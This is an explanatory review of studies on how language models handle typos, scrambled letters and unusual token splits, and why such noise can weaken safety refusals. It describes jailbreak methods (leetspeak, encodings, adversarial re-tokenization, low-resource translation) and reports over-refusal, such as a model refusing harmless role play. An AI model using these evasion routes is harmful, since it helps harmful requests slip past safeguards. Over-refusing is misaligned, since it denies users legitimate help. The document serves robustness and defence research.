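The same process can start from single letters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models text with one token per character. They then blocked attention between the characters of each original token. Doing so in the first five layers reduced the share of tokens the models recovered. Accuracy on ordinary questions also fell sharply when the blocking began in the early layers, but much less when it began later. Longer tokens were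 generally harder to recover. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B recovered 86 percent of two-letter tokens but only 39 percent of those with five or more letters.

### Are there special parts for typos?

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward blocks, that respond specifically to typos. They compared each neuron's activity on "a youneg swan" with its activity on the clean phrase and on the re-split control. They then switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons with the largest excess activity on the misspelled phrase, which they called "typo neurons".

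Switching off the typo neurons in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lowered accuracy on inputs with one typo from 0.86 to 0.73, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.87. But switching off the typo neurons also lowered accuracy on clean text, from 1.00 to 0.84, so they mattered at least as much for text without typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process ordinary grammar and word structure. A model probably has no separate spelling corrector that developers could remove without damaging its ordinary reading.

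The results are similar for attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. The heads that responded most distinctively to typos mostly spread their attention more widely over the text instead of concentrating on particular tokens. In the largest Gemma 2 model, switching them off cut accuracy on clean text to 0.69, while switching off the same number of random heads cut it to 0.35. These heads were therefore not especially important, even for typos.

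Every model had many typo neurons in its middle layers. The Gemma models also had many near the input, while the Llama and Qwen models had more near the output. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts, so some of these neurons may be damaged by the typo instead of repairing it.

### How much does context help?

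Tsuji and colleagues think the middle layers use the rest of the sentence to resolve typos, partly because earlier research found that those layers combine information from the whole context. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly little sign of this. They scrambled the inner letters of long words ("relationship" became "relatinioshp", for example) and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the scrambled word's last piece and the original word.

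With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the final similarity was nearly perfect in the three Llama models. With all of them scrambled, it reached only about 0.5. Removing the context hardly changed either result. Unlike human readers, the models didn't rely more on context when a word was badly scrambled.

On the other hand, *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that context can often settle which word a scramble stands for. Typoglycemia is the popular name for people's ability to read words with jumbled middles. Some words, such as "form" and "from", become indistinguishable when their inner letters move. Such collisions were fairly rare in the large collection of British English the study examined, and BERT, an older language model from Google, could use the surrounding words to tell the candidates apart.

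The two results are compatible. Wei and colleagues used words of at least ten letters, which usually have only one plausible reading, so context could add little. BERT also reads in both directions, whereas the vector for a word in a chat model can receive information only from earlier text. If a later word clears up an ambiguity, the effect appears at a later position, where Wei and colleagues did not measure it. In "Dr Smith is a doctro", "Dr" comes before the misspelled word and can help the model read it, but the letters alone would probably be enough to identify "doctor".

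### Scrambled letters and shuffled words

Yu and colleagues measured how far models can read when every word is affected. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Clean | Inner letters scrambled | All letters scrambled | Neighbouring words swapped | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.3% | 29.8% | 6.5% | 30.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 30.8% | 68.5% | 37.0% |
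| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.0% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 82.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 85.0% | 56.3% |

Keeping the first and last letters in place helped every model, and scrambling the beginning of a word usually did more damage than scrambling the end. GPT-4o lost only 9 points when all the letters within words were scrambled, but more than 35 when the words themselves were shuffled. It could usually work out a word from its letters, but a mathematics problem depends on details such as who gave how many apples to whom, and shuffling the words can destroy that information.

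Accuracy fell less on tasks that depend less on exact relations. On yes/no questions about a passage, GPT-4o scored 91.3 percent on clean text and 92.0 percent with the words shuffled. Even Gemma 2 2B lost only 3.5 points. Guessing gets about half of these questions right, so the test is lenient, but the scores suggest a model can often get the gist from the words alone.

Part of the reason lies in how attention handles position. For each pair of tokens, attention computes a score that determines how much one draws on the other. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, found that this score is close to a simple sum,

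*w*(*i* − *j*, **q**, **k**) ≈ *f*(**q**, *i* − *j*) + *g*(**q**, **k**).

Here **q** is a vector that represents the information relevant to the token at position *i*, and **k** represents the information available from the token at position *j*. The term *f* depends on the distance between the two tokens, and *g* depends on their content. The sum of *f* and *g* had a correlation of 0.959 with the real attention scores. Moving a word a few places changes *f* but not *g*, so attention can still pick out a relevant word that has moved.

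Han and Ji then asked the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 questions about research papers. Its accuracy was 42.53 percent on the original text, 42.34 percent after they moved 5 percent of the tokens by up to five places, and 37.39 percent after they moved half of them.

Word order still matters, but less in the early layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same sentences. When one of two models received a shuffled version, the overall similarity fell from 0.47 to 0.22, while a paraphrase reduced it only to 0.44. In the first layer, though, shuffled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones. Early layers seem to register mainly which words are present, and the effect of word order builds up through the middle of the network.

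A model can also recover the meaning without recovering the exact text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled versions of fixed expressions, which have only one conventional order. The models often explained a scrambled expression correctly but could not put it back in order.

### What the rest of the text cannot supply

A model can still read noisy text largely because text is redundant and the model draws on many parts of it. Suppose a user writes "How long should I bkae a sponge cake in the oven at 180 degrees?" The letters of "bkae" suggest "bake", and "cake" and "oven" would make the topic clear even if the model couldn't read the verb. But if a typo turns 180 into 108, the spelling doesn't reveal the mistake. The model may recognize that 108 degrees is too cool for a cake, but it can't tell which temperature the user meant.

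Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found this pattern in mathematics problems. They swapped neighbouring characters in 10 percent of the words. Among problems that four small models had solved in clean form, the models got 77 percent wrong when the swaps damaged a number and 33 percent wrong when they did not. Once the researchers accounted for whether a number was damaged, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the attention those tokens received predicted the errors. In another test, damaging the relevant part of a problem lowered accuracy by 21 points, while the same damage to an irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

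The damaged pieces still contain useful information. When Zhu and colleagues suppressed attention to unusual tokens, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by up to 31 points. Giving the models the attention pattern from the clean text, but leaving the damaged tokens in place, made three of the four models worse because they now attended strongly to the wrong content. Restoring the tokens alone reliably helped only one model. Restoring both the tokens and the attention pattern recovered 45 to 71 percent of the loss in three of the four.

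Half-broken text can be harder for a model to read than text broken into single characters. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) gradually broke words apart until every character stood alone, then asked models to find exact passages. Performance fell when the damage was moderate and recovered when it was extreme. The study proposes that models read nearly normal text by words and heavily broken text by characters, and do worst on text in between. This explanation remains a hypothesis.

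In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that the performance of very different models fell along nearly the same curve under word-level noise, such as dropped words, but diverged under character-level noise. They attribute this to tokenization, since changing one character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a word does.

Larger models generally tolerate more noise. With one typo in each definition, Tsuji and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.86, 0.93 and 0.95 for the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, a 10 percent typo rate reduced performance by 9.9 percent in small Gemma models and 3.7 percent in large ones. However, Wei and colleagues found that the largest of their three Llama models, with 70 billion parameters, moved away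 from the original meaning of heavily scrambled words in its later layers, perhaps because it began to treat them as different words.

Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily help either. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, on a smaller set of questions with neighbouring-key typos in 10 percent of the words. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. The larger drop was about the same as that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

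## Does the training data explain it?

One explanation for the asymmetry is that safety training covers too little noisy text. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known version of this explanation, which it calls mismatched generalization.

### The argument and its predictions

Pretraining uses larger and more varied data than safety fine-tuning, so what a model learns in pretraining should generalize to a wider range of inputs unlike its training examples. The model will then understand some harmful requests that its safety training doesn't generalize to, and it will answer them as it would any other request.

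Wei and colleagues proposed a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt puts the model's training to follow instructions in conflict with its training to refuse. A misspelling adds no instruction, so this cause has little to do with noise.

Their clearest example of mismatched generalization used encoded text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read it, and the researchers labelled 91 percent of its replies to prompts in one encoding "unclear". The more capable GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with some encoded requests that it refused in plain text. The researchers concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because a model could gain new abilities without learning to refuse harmful requests that use them. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

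The researchers could not see the training data, so they inferred from the models' behaviour what the safety examples lacked, and acknowledged that this was only indirect confirmation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the idea in terms of the kinds of language that training covers, and adds that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the failures to safety training that overfits its examples, and reports a test with combined attacks that supports this.

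If the argument is right, refusal should fail most on rare forms of text. Adding noisy examples to safety training should fix this, but the fix should carry over poorly to kinds of noise the new examples leave out.

Harmful compliance should peak at input forms that are rare in safety training but still familiar from pretraining, rather than at the rarest forms, which the model may be unable to read.

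### Do rare forms weaken refusal most?

The evidence for this is poor. Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests in leetspeak. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to three of them, compared with one when the requests were spelled normally, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none in either form. With another simple respelling, GPT-4 answered five and Claude answered two. With only 32 requests, differences this small could be due to chance.

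The results are roughly the reverse of the prediction. In Maddula's larger evaluation, the models mostly misread the strangest forms, and they complied less often even with the strange requests they did understand. The best evidence of weakened refusal on single tries came from ordinary misspellings in *SORRY-Bench*, and misspellings are surely the most common kind of noise.

A defender of the argument could reply that leetspeak is rare in ordinary prose but well known as a way to evade filters, so developers may have trained their models to refuse harmful requests written in it. Safety data could then cover leetspeak better than it covers typing errors. This may be true, but nobody has published the counts needed to check it.

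### Adding noise to the training data

The most detailed test of the repair comes from a separate safety classifier, a model that screens requests before a chat model answers them. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to label text as safe or unsafe. They used 464,092 examples in Russian and English. They had garbled about 8 percent of these in one of eight ways, such as inserting symbols or capitalizing letters at random. They garbled harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because otherwise the classifier could have learned to flag anything that looked strange.

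The researchers tested the classifier on 345 harmful and 450 harmless requests in Russian, each in clean form and in eight altered versions. One version imitates typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, so that "привет" ("hello") becomes `ghbdtn`. An early build of the classifier missed 67.5 percent of the harmful requests in this version. The scripts that garbled the training and test examples had converted a few letters differently. For "хлеб" ("bread"), the training script would have produced `[kt,` and the test script `хktб`. The researchers made the scripts consistent and later rebalanced the garbled examples, and the released classifier missed 12.5 percent.

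Oblakov and colleagues caution that the builds differed in other ways, so the comparison shows the direction of the change but not how much of it came from the corrected data. In an earlier experiment that was closer to a controlled test, they removed the keyboard-layout examples from the training data, and the share of harmful keyboard-layout requests that the classifier missed rose from 35.7 percent to 62.6 percent. Training on a particular kind of noise therefore seems to help a classifier detect harm under that noise.

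This supports the claim that coverage matters, but perhaps not the full mismatched generalization argument, which requires a model that can already read the noisy text and lacks only safety training on it. A model this small may not have been able to read "ghbdtn" before fine-tuning. If so, the added examples taught it to read the text, and its earlier misses happened because it couldn't. Asking the model ordinary questions in the same garbled form before and after fine-tuning would distinguish the two explanations.

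A classifier only has to label a request as unsafe, while a chat model has to recognise the harm and then decline to help. Examples that improve a classifier's detection wouldn't necessarily make a chat model refuse.

### The cost in false alarms

Noise raised the share of harmless requests that HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged as unsafe from 5.3 to 13.9 percent, a factor of about 2.6, on a subset of 450 requests. The classifier flagged only 1.6 percent of the full set of 4,234 clean harmless requests, but comparing that figure with the 13.9 percent overstates the effect of noise because the subset was harder.

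Training on noise also need not account for all of that increase, since a classifier without such training may distrust odd-looking text too. Oblakov and colleagues considered using a 32-billion-parameter model to teach the small one, but on a sample of test items the large model flagged 82.7 percent of the harmless keyboard-layout requests, while the small classifier flagged 25.3 percent of them. Examples of harmless garbled text may have taught the small classifier that strange spelling is not in itself a sign of harm.

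The developers could not reduce missed harmful requests and false alarms together. The build just before the released one missed 6.1 percent of harmful keyboard-layout requests but flagged 35.8 percent of harmless ones. Rebalancing the examples cut these false alarms to 26.2 percent but raised the misses to 12.5 percent. The developers then tried six more rounds of added data. One round, aimed at false alarms, reduced them to 22.2 percent but raised misses on garbled harmful requests from 9.7 to 11.6 percent, and the developers did not adopt it.

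The developers never trained a larger version, so the classifier's size may be part of the problem. They did run other companies' classifiers, including three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on the same garbled requests.

| Classifier | Size | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 18% | 4% |
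| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 15% | 5% |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest, but its developers wrote this test and used it to guide their work. The largest Qwen3Guard missed almost as few and raised far fewer false alarms. Both error rates were lower for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard than for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. A more capable model may therefore depend less on training with noisy examples, or raise fewer false alarms at the same detection rate.

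More safety data can make a chat model refuse too many harmless requests even when all the text is clean. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on plain statements of refusal with safety training on explanations of why the request is a problem. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 256 examples with plain statements, complied with 48 percent of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With 1,024 examples, it complied with 24 percent. When the replies gave only explanations, it complied with 71 percent at both sizes. Compliance on a standard test of harmful requests was 3 percent or less in all four cases. Developers who add noisy examples may therefore be able to limit refusals of harmless requests by using replies that explain the problem, though the experiment did not include noise.

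### Noise that the training left out

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's garbled training examples did not include three of the eight alterations in its test: all lower case, all upper case, and an informal rewrite.

| Version of the request | Training examples | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (not garbled) | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | 0 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All upper case | 0 | 7.0% | 17.3% |
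| Russian in Latin letters | 3,566 | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Symbols inserted | 6,474 | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Symbols replaced | 6,299 | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 3,548 | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Random capitals | 6,163 | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Informal rewrite | 0 | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The result for the informal rewrite fits the argument, since the classifier missed more than twice as many requests in that form as in any form it had trained on. But it missed fewer requests in upper or lower case than in any of the trained forms, which does not fit. However, the alterations differ in severity. Lower case barely changes a sentence, while an informal rewrite can change the words as well as their spelling. Training on random capitals may also have helped with text in all capitals.

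Removing one kind of noise from training avoids this problem because the test requests stay the same, so the resulting rise in misses from 35.7 to 62.6 percent is better evidence that training carries over poorly between kinds of noise than the differences within the table. The disagreement over "хлеб" suggests that training can carry over poorly even between two versions of the same noise, although the developers did not isolate the effect of that disagreement.

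Wei and colleagues saw something similar with role play. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused every role-play prompt they tried, including one with a harmless request. Other kinds of prompt still got past its refusals, so the training seems to have worked only against the kind of attack it covered, while also making the model refuse harmless role play.

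Safety training may carry over better to noisy inputs if it teaches a model the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains a model on the text of safety rules and teaches it to reason about them before it answers. In the published example, the reasoning model o1 receives an encoded request, decodes it in its reasoning, checks it against the rules and refuses. Because the model checks the decoded text, it doesn't need separate safety training on encoded requests. The same could be true of misspelled requests if the model corrects the words before deciding how to respond.

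OpenAI reports that the method generalizes strongly to safety cases unlike those in training, which is evidence against the prediction of poor generalization. But later research suggests that the method has limits. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) found that models trained on the reasoning of stronger models could keep unsafe behaviour from their base models even after learning the new way of reasoning.

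### Languages as a parallel case

Translation differs from noise, but it offers another way to study uneven training data because some languages have far more text available than others. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages and grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for each. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8 percent of the requests in the top tier, which includes English and Spanish, and more than 70 percent in the two lowest tiers.

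Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, also refused less in the lower tiers. The failure rate in the lowest tier was nearly 80 percent for Llama, about 55 percent for Qwen and about 35 percent for Aya. So models of similar size can differ greatly on the same languages, and the tiers alone don't explain why.

The overall trend fits mismatched generalization, but the tiers don't measure the mismatch. They rank languages by how much general training data they have, while the argument depends on the gap between pretraining coverage and safety training coverage. A language with little text of either kind might not have a large gap. The benchmark also counts any coherent reply other than a refusal as a failure, so a model that misunderstood a request and answered something else would raise the failure rate. Such misunderstandings are most likely in the lowest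 tier.

Some results don't follow the tiers even roughly. Aya's refusal rate mostly fell more gradually than those of the other two models, but the model failed to refuse 95 percent of the requests in Swahili, a third-tier language. When the researchers wrote the translations in another script, refusal nearly disappeared for some well-resourced languages and was almost complete for some of the least resourced. When they mixed translated words into English sentences, refusal varied much less from tier to tier. Ifebi and colleagues call the tiers an imperfect proxy for risk.

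They also trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activations. In the top three tiers, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85 percent of the time, even though the models often failed to refuse in the third tier. For Yoruba and Zulu, in the lowest tier, the probes did little better than guessing in the late layers. So in the third tier, the information that a request is harmful seems to survive translation better than the tendency to refuse it. If so, a lack of safety training in those languages is not a full explanation.

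*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* reports a smaller example in Bangla, which many speakers write in Latin letters. Using Latin letters lowered the models' comprehension by only about five points, to 83.8 percent. The models repeated slurs in 95.5 percent of replies, up from 92.8 percent, but that increase is small enough to be chance.

### Was the safety data clean to begin with?

Some safety examples come from ordinary users, who make typing errors. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, includes jailbreak prompts that people had written and used online, and very likely some contain misspellings. The claim that safety data is mostly clean is therefore an assumption, and developers have published little that would test it.

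Even if misspelled examples are rare in the safety data, there might be enough of them for a model to learn from. If 2 percent of 10,000 safety examples contain a typo, the model sees 200 misspelled ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, 256 examples were enough to bring a model's compliance on one test of harmful requests down to 3 percent. The two cases aren't equivalent, since a misspelled example may teach a model nothing about other misspellings.

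If safety data does cover ordinary typos, misspelling should have little effect on refusal. It had no clear effect in most of the *SORRY-Bench* models, but it did affect Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Without seeing the data, attributing these exceptions to cleaner safety data would only restate the result. The whole explanation has the same problem, because whether refusal fails or holds, one can always assume that the data missed or covered that form of text.

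To avoid this, researchers would have to measure coverage before testing the models. They could count how often each kind of noise appears in pretraining and in safety data, predict where the gap is largest, and only then measure refusal and understanding. Olmo 3 would be a suitable model because its training data is public.

### The role of chance

Even complete knowledge of the training data would not be enough to predict exactly which requests get past a model's refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three 1-billion-parameter models for each of 25 pretraining data recipes. The three models came from separate pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only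 the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers calculated how often it failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each correlation *r* by √(*ρ*ₐ*ρ*ᵦ), where *ρ*ₐ and *ρ*ᵦ measure how consistent each model's rates are across its own replies.

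| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts. The correlation between models' failures was 0.173 lower when the models came from separate runs on the same data, and only another 0.032 lower when the data differed too. Repeating a run with its original seed raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.844 among the original and repeated runs, compared with 0.814 for separate seeds on that data. The repeated runs still differed because tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic can change the course of training.

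The data still mattered for how often a model failed. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variation in overall failure rates to the data recipe, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the order of the safety examples. The recipe estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 12 to 70 percent. So pretraining data may have a large effect on how many prompts get past a model's refusals but little effect on which ones do.

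This study doesn't directly test mismatched generalization. It varied the pretraining data and kept the safety data fixed, apart from one check with a replacement set, which gave almost the same gap between shared and separate runs. It also used jailbreak prompts rather than typos. All 150 models had the same safety training, which may be one reason even models with different pretraining data correlated at 0.779. Another is that some prompts are probably harder than others for any model to refuse.

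The results do show that chance can easily distort an experiment on training data. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes wrongly 23.4 percent of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Oblakov and colleagues trained their final classifier three times, and its score on garbled requests varied by only about 0.01, but all three versions started from the same pretrained model. To find out whether misspelled safety examples help, researchers would need to fine-tune models from several pretraining runs, with and without those examples.

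## Is tokenization the cause?

Adding misspelled examples to safety training may restore refusal, but that wouldn't show whether the changed letters or the changed tokens had weakened it. The token explanation is that refusal depends on familiar tokens, so it weakens when a misspelling splits a word into smaller tokens, even if the model can still recognize the word.

### Changing the split but not the text

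The cleanest test keeps every letter and changes only how the text is split into tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer normally splits into "p / enguin", though its vocabulary allows other splits.

| Split of "penguin" | Tokens | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| p / enguin | 2 | The canonical split |
| peng / uin | 2 | The boundary has moved |
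| peng / u / i / n | 4 | One piece is broken up further |
| p / e / n / g / u / i / n | 7 | Every letter stands alone |

A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the word into tokens. For "penguin" the maximum is 64, but the actual number is lower because every piece has to be in the vocabulary.

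Geh and colleagues found that splitting the same text into different tokens can by itself make a model less likely to refuse. They suggest that safety training steers the model away from harmful answers mainly when the text is split in the canonical way, so it works less well on other splits.

### How much do models still understand?

Zheng and colleagues tested how well three instruction-tuned models understood re-split text, using 20 benchmarks that included science questions, common sense, reading and mathematics. In one condition they broke the canonical tokens into smaller pieces at random. This adds boundaries but never moves them, so it could not produce "peng / uin". In the other condition they split the text into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

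| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of these models had trained on such splits. The models that did better on normal text also kept more of their performance on split text, and finer splits generally lowered performance more.

Some large losses are not visible in the averages. With single-character tokens, OLMo 2 fell from 85.4 to 36.4 percent on easy science questions, where guessing would get about 25 percent because most have four options. Even Qwen2.5 fell from 72.4 to 45.8 percent on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, where guessing would get about 50 percent. A model can therefore keep most of its average score and still misread particular kinds of sentence.

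All three models held up better when they wrote an answer than when they picked one from a list. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's own reply uses normal tokens, which the model can draw on as it continues. A refusal usually comes in the opening words, before the model has written much to draw on.

The canonical split is the one the model trained on, but it isn't necessarily the best for every task. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100 / 000 / 0". When the researchers grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Splitting code into single characters raised accuracy at describing what the code does from 68.6 to 82.9 percent.

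The study measured understanding but not refusal. Its results suggest that random re-splitting is fairly light noise for Qwen2.5 but much heavier for OLMo 2.

### Fluent replies come from fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues also asked when in training models learn to cope with unusual splits. They gave requests split into single characters to successive versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 (which starts from a Llama base model). The base models wrote near-gibberish, and at best about 32 percent of their words appeared in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

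Yet the base models could recognise the words. When asked to repeat re-split words, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 percent. The researchers then showed each model a real misspelling and an unusually split but correct word, and asked which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8 percent, which is close to chance. Both models seem to mistake unusual splits for misspellings. A base model continues text in the style it is given, so it imitates the apparent mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model replies in normal English.

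To find out what fine-tuning contributes, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model on instructions and replies. The model then scored 0.79 on the same spelling measure when given requests split into single characters. The score fell to 0.07 when they removed the markers that separate the request from the reply. It reached only 0.18 when they kept the markers but replaced each instruction and reply with two halves of a single passage. The model apparently has to learn that its reply is a separate turn in a conversation and needn't match the style of what came before.

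This is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning as a whole generalizes poorly. The fine-tuning examples contained no unusual token splits, but the habit of replying fluently still carried over to text split that way. Refusal may carry over less easily because a model should refuse only some requests and has to tell which ones, whereas it can reply fluently to any request without classifying it first.

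Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found that tolerance of unusual token splits develops more gradually. They tested successive versions of OLMo 2 7B on a set of programming problems, with the text tokenized normally and split at random. Success on the randomly split problems rose slowly during pretraining and sharply after supervised fine-tuning, but so did success on the normal versions, in much the same way. They conclude that this tolerance follows a model's general competence and is not a separate skill. Part of what fine-tuning adds may be a better ability to answer questions.

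They also compared the model's internal vectors. If **h**⁰ is the vector at the last token of a normally split prompt, and **h**ᵘ is the vector for a re-split version at the same layer, the displacement is

**x** = **h**ᵘ − **h**⁰.

If the split made no difference to the model, **x** would be zero. Over pretraining, the average displacement shrank in every layer they examined except the last, but it never reached zero. It grew in the last layer, but that growth is hard to interpret because the last layer only rescales the output of the layer before. The remaining difference is small enough for the model to solve many of the problems, but it could still change a close decision between refusing and complying.

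### Why typos are a harder case

A developer can easily remove the failure caused by unusual splits by turning the tokens back into text and running the tokenizer again, which returns every row of the "penguin" table to "p / enguin". Most services effectively do this already because, as *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) notes, people generally give a language model text. The failure mainly affects systems that accept token numbers directly, including models that people run on their own computers.

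Canonical re-splitting does nothing for a typo, because GPT-4o's "doct / ro" is already the canonical split of "doctro".

The tokenization explanation therefore has two versions, which make different predictions. Refusal might depend on the tokenizer splitting text in its usual, canonical way, or it might depend on words not being broken into pieces. *SORRY-Bench* found that compliance rose in two misspelling tests. Broken words could explain those rises, but non-canonical splits can't, because the tokenizers would have split the misspelled text in their usual way.

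In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026), Li, Liu and Wu argue that breaking up safety-critical words is a central cause of weakened refusal, and report that three public safety-training datasets contain no deliberately fragmented inputs. This would combine the tokenization and training-data explanations. However, the datasets could still contain accidental typos, which also break up words.

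Maddula's evaluation provides some evidence against a simple version of this account, in which refusal weakens because noise disturbs the words' tokens. Invisible characters changed the tokens but left nearly every request readable, and the five models together complied less often than on clean text. Mistral 7B became more compliant with the emoji question, even though every word was intact.

Tokens can also affect refusal when no words are broken up. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found that adding a single character can lower refusal in some models. They attribute this to the contexts in which such single-character tokens appear in pretraining text, which favour other kinds of reply. This explanation depends partly on tokenization, because common characters usually merge into longer tokens and rarely stand alone, and partly on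 what the model learned from the text around those rare tokens.

Typos may also do harm without breaking a word into more pieces. *Latent Undertow* used typos that left the number of tokens unchanged and still found large shifts in the model's internal vectors. These typos still changed which tokens the model received, but extra fragments can't explain the shifts.

Jain and colleagues found that, with the same number of attempts, OLMo 2 solved more programming problems from prompts with typos than from re-split prompts. They take the gap as a sign that typos act through the changed text as well as through the split. This is plausible, but the re-split prompts also contained more tokens, so they were probably more fragmented, and that alone might have made them harder.

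A fairer comparison would match the fragmentation, as Tsuji and colleagues did with their re-split controls. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 clean requests, 90 of the re-split ones and 80 of the misspelled ones. Splitting would then account for about 5 of the 15 lost refusals, and the changed letters for the other 10. This division would be only approximate, because models seem to treat re-split words as misspellings, which might itself cause the drop in refusal after re-splitting.

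Training with BPE-dropout could provide another test. This method randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, so the same word is split in several ways. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that such methods deserve further study for robustness in general. If developers applied BPE-dropout only to the safety examples, the model would learn to refuse across many splits without training on any new misspellings. If it then refused re-split harmful requests more reliably, that would support the idea that safety training is too closely tied to the canonical split. If it also refused misspelled harmful requests more reliably, that would suggest that typos weaken refusal partly by changing how words are split.

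Some noise can be removed before text is split into tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, and on text in decorative Unicode characters the models lost an average of 53 percent of their accuracy. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11 percent, because that tokenizer first converts such characters to plain ones. As a result, it can't represent the original styling. This conversion wouldn't fix "doctro", which would need a spelling corrector because its letters are already plain.

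### Filtering by the length of tokens

A tokenizer breaks unfamiliar text into short pieces, so short tokens can be a sign that a prompt is unusual. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter that flags a prompt if it averages too few characters per token. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher replaces each letter with another, the passage takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token.

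They tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including reversed text and leetspeak. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, and separated ordinary prompts from encoded ones with an overall accuracy of 99.7 to 99.9 percent. The filter could also detect encoded text as short as about three tokens. It adds almost no computation, since the system has to tokenize every prompt anyway.

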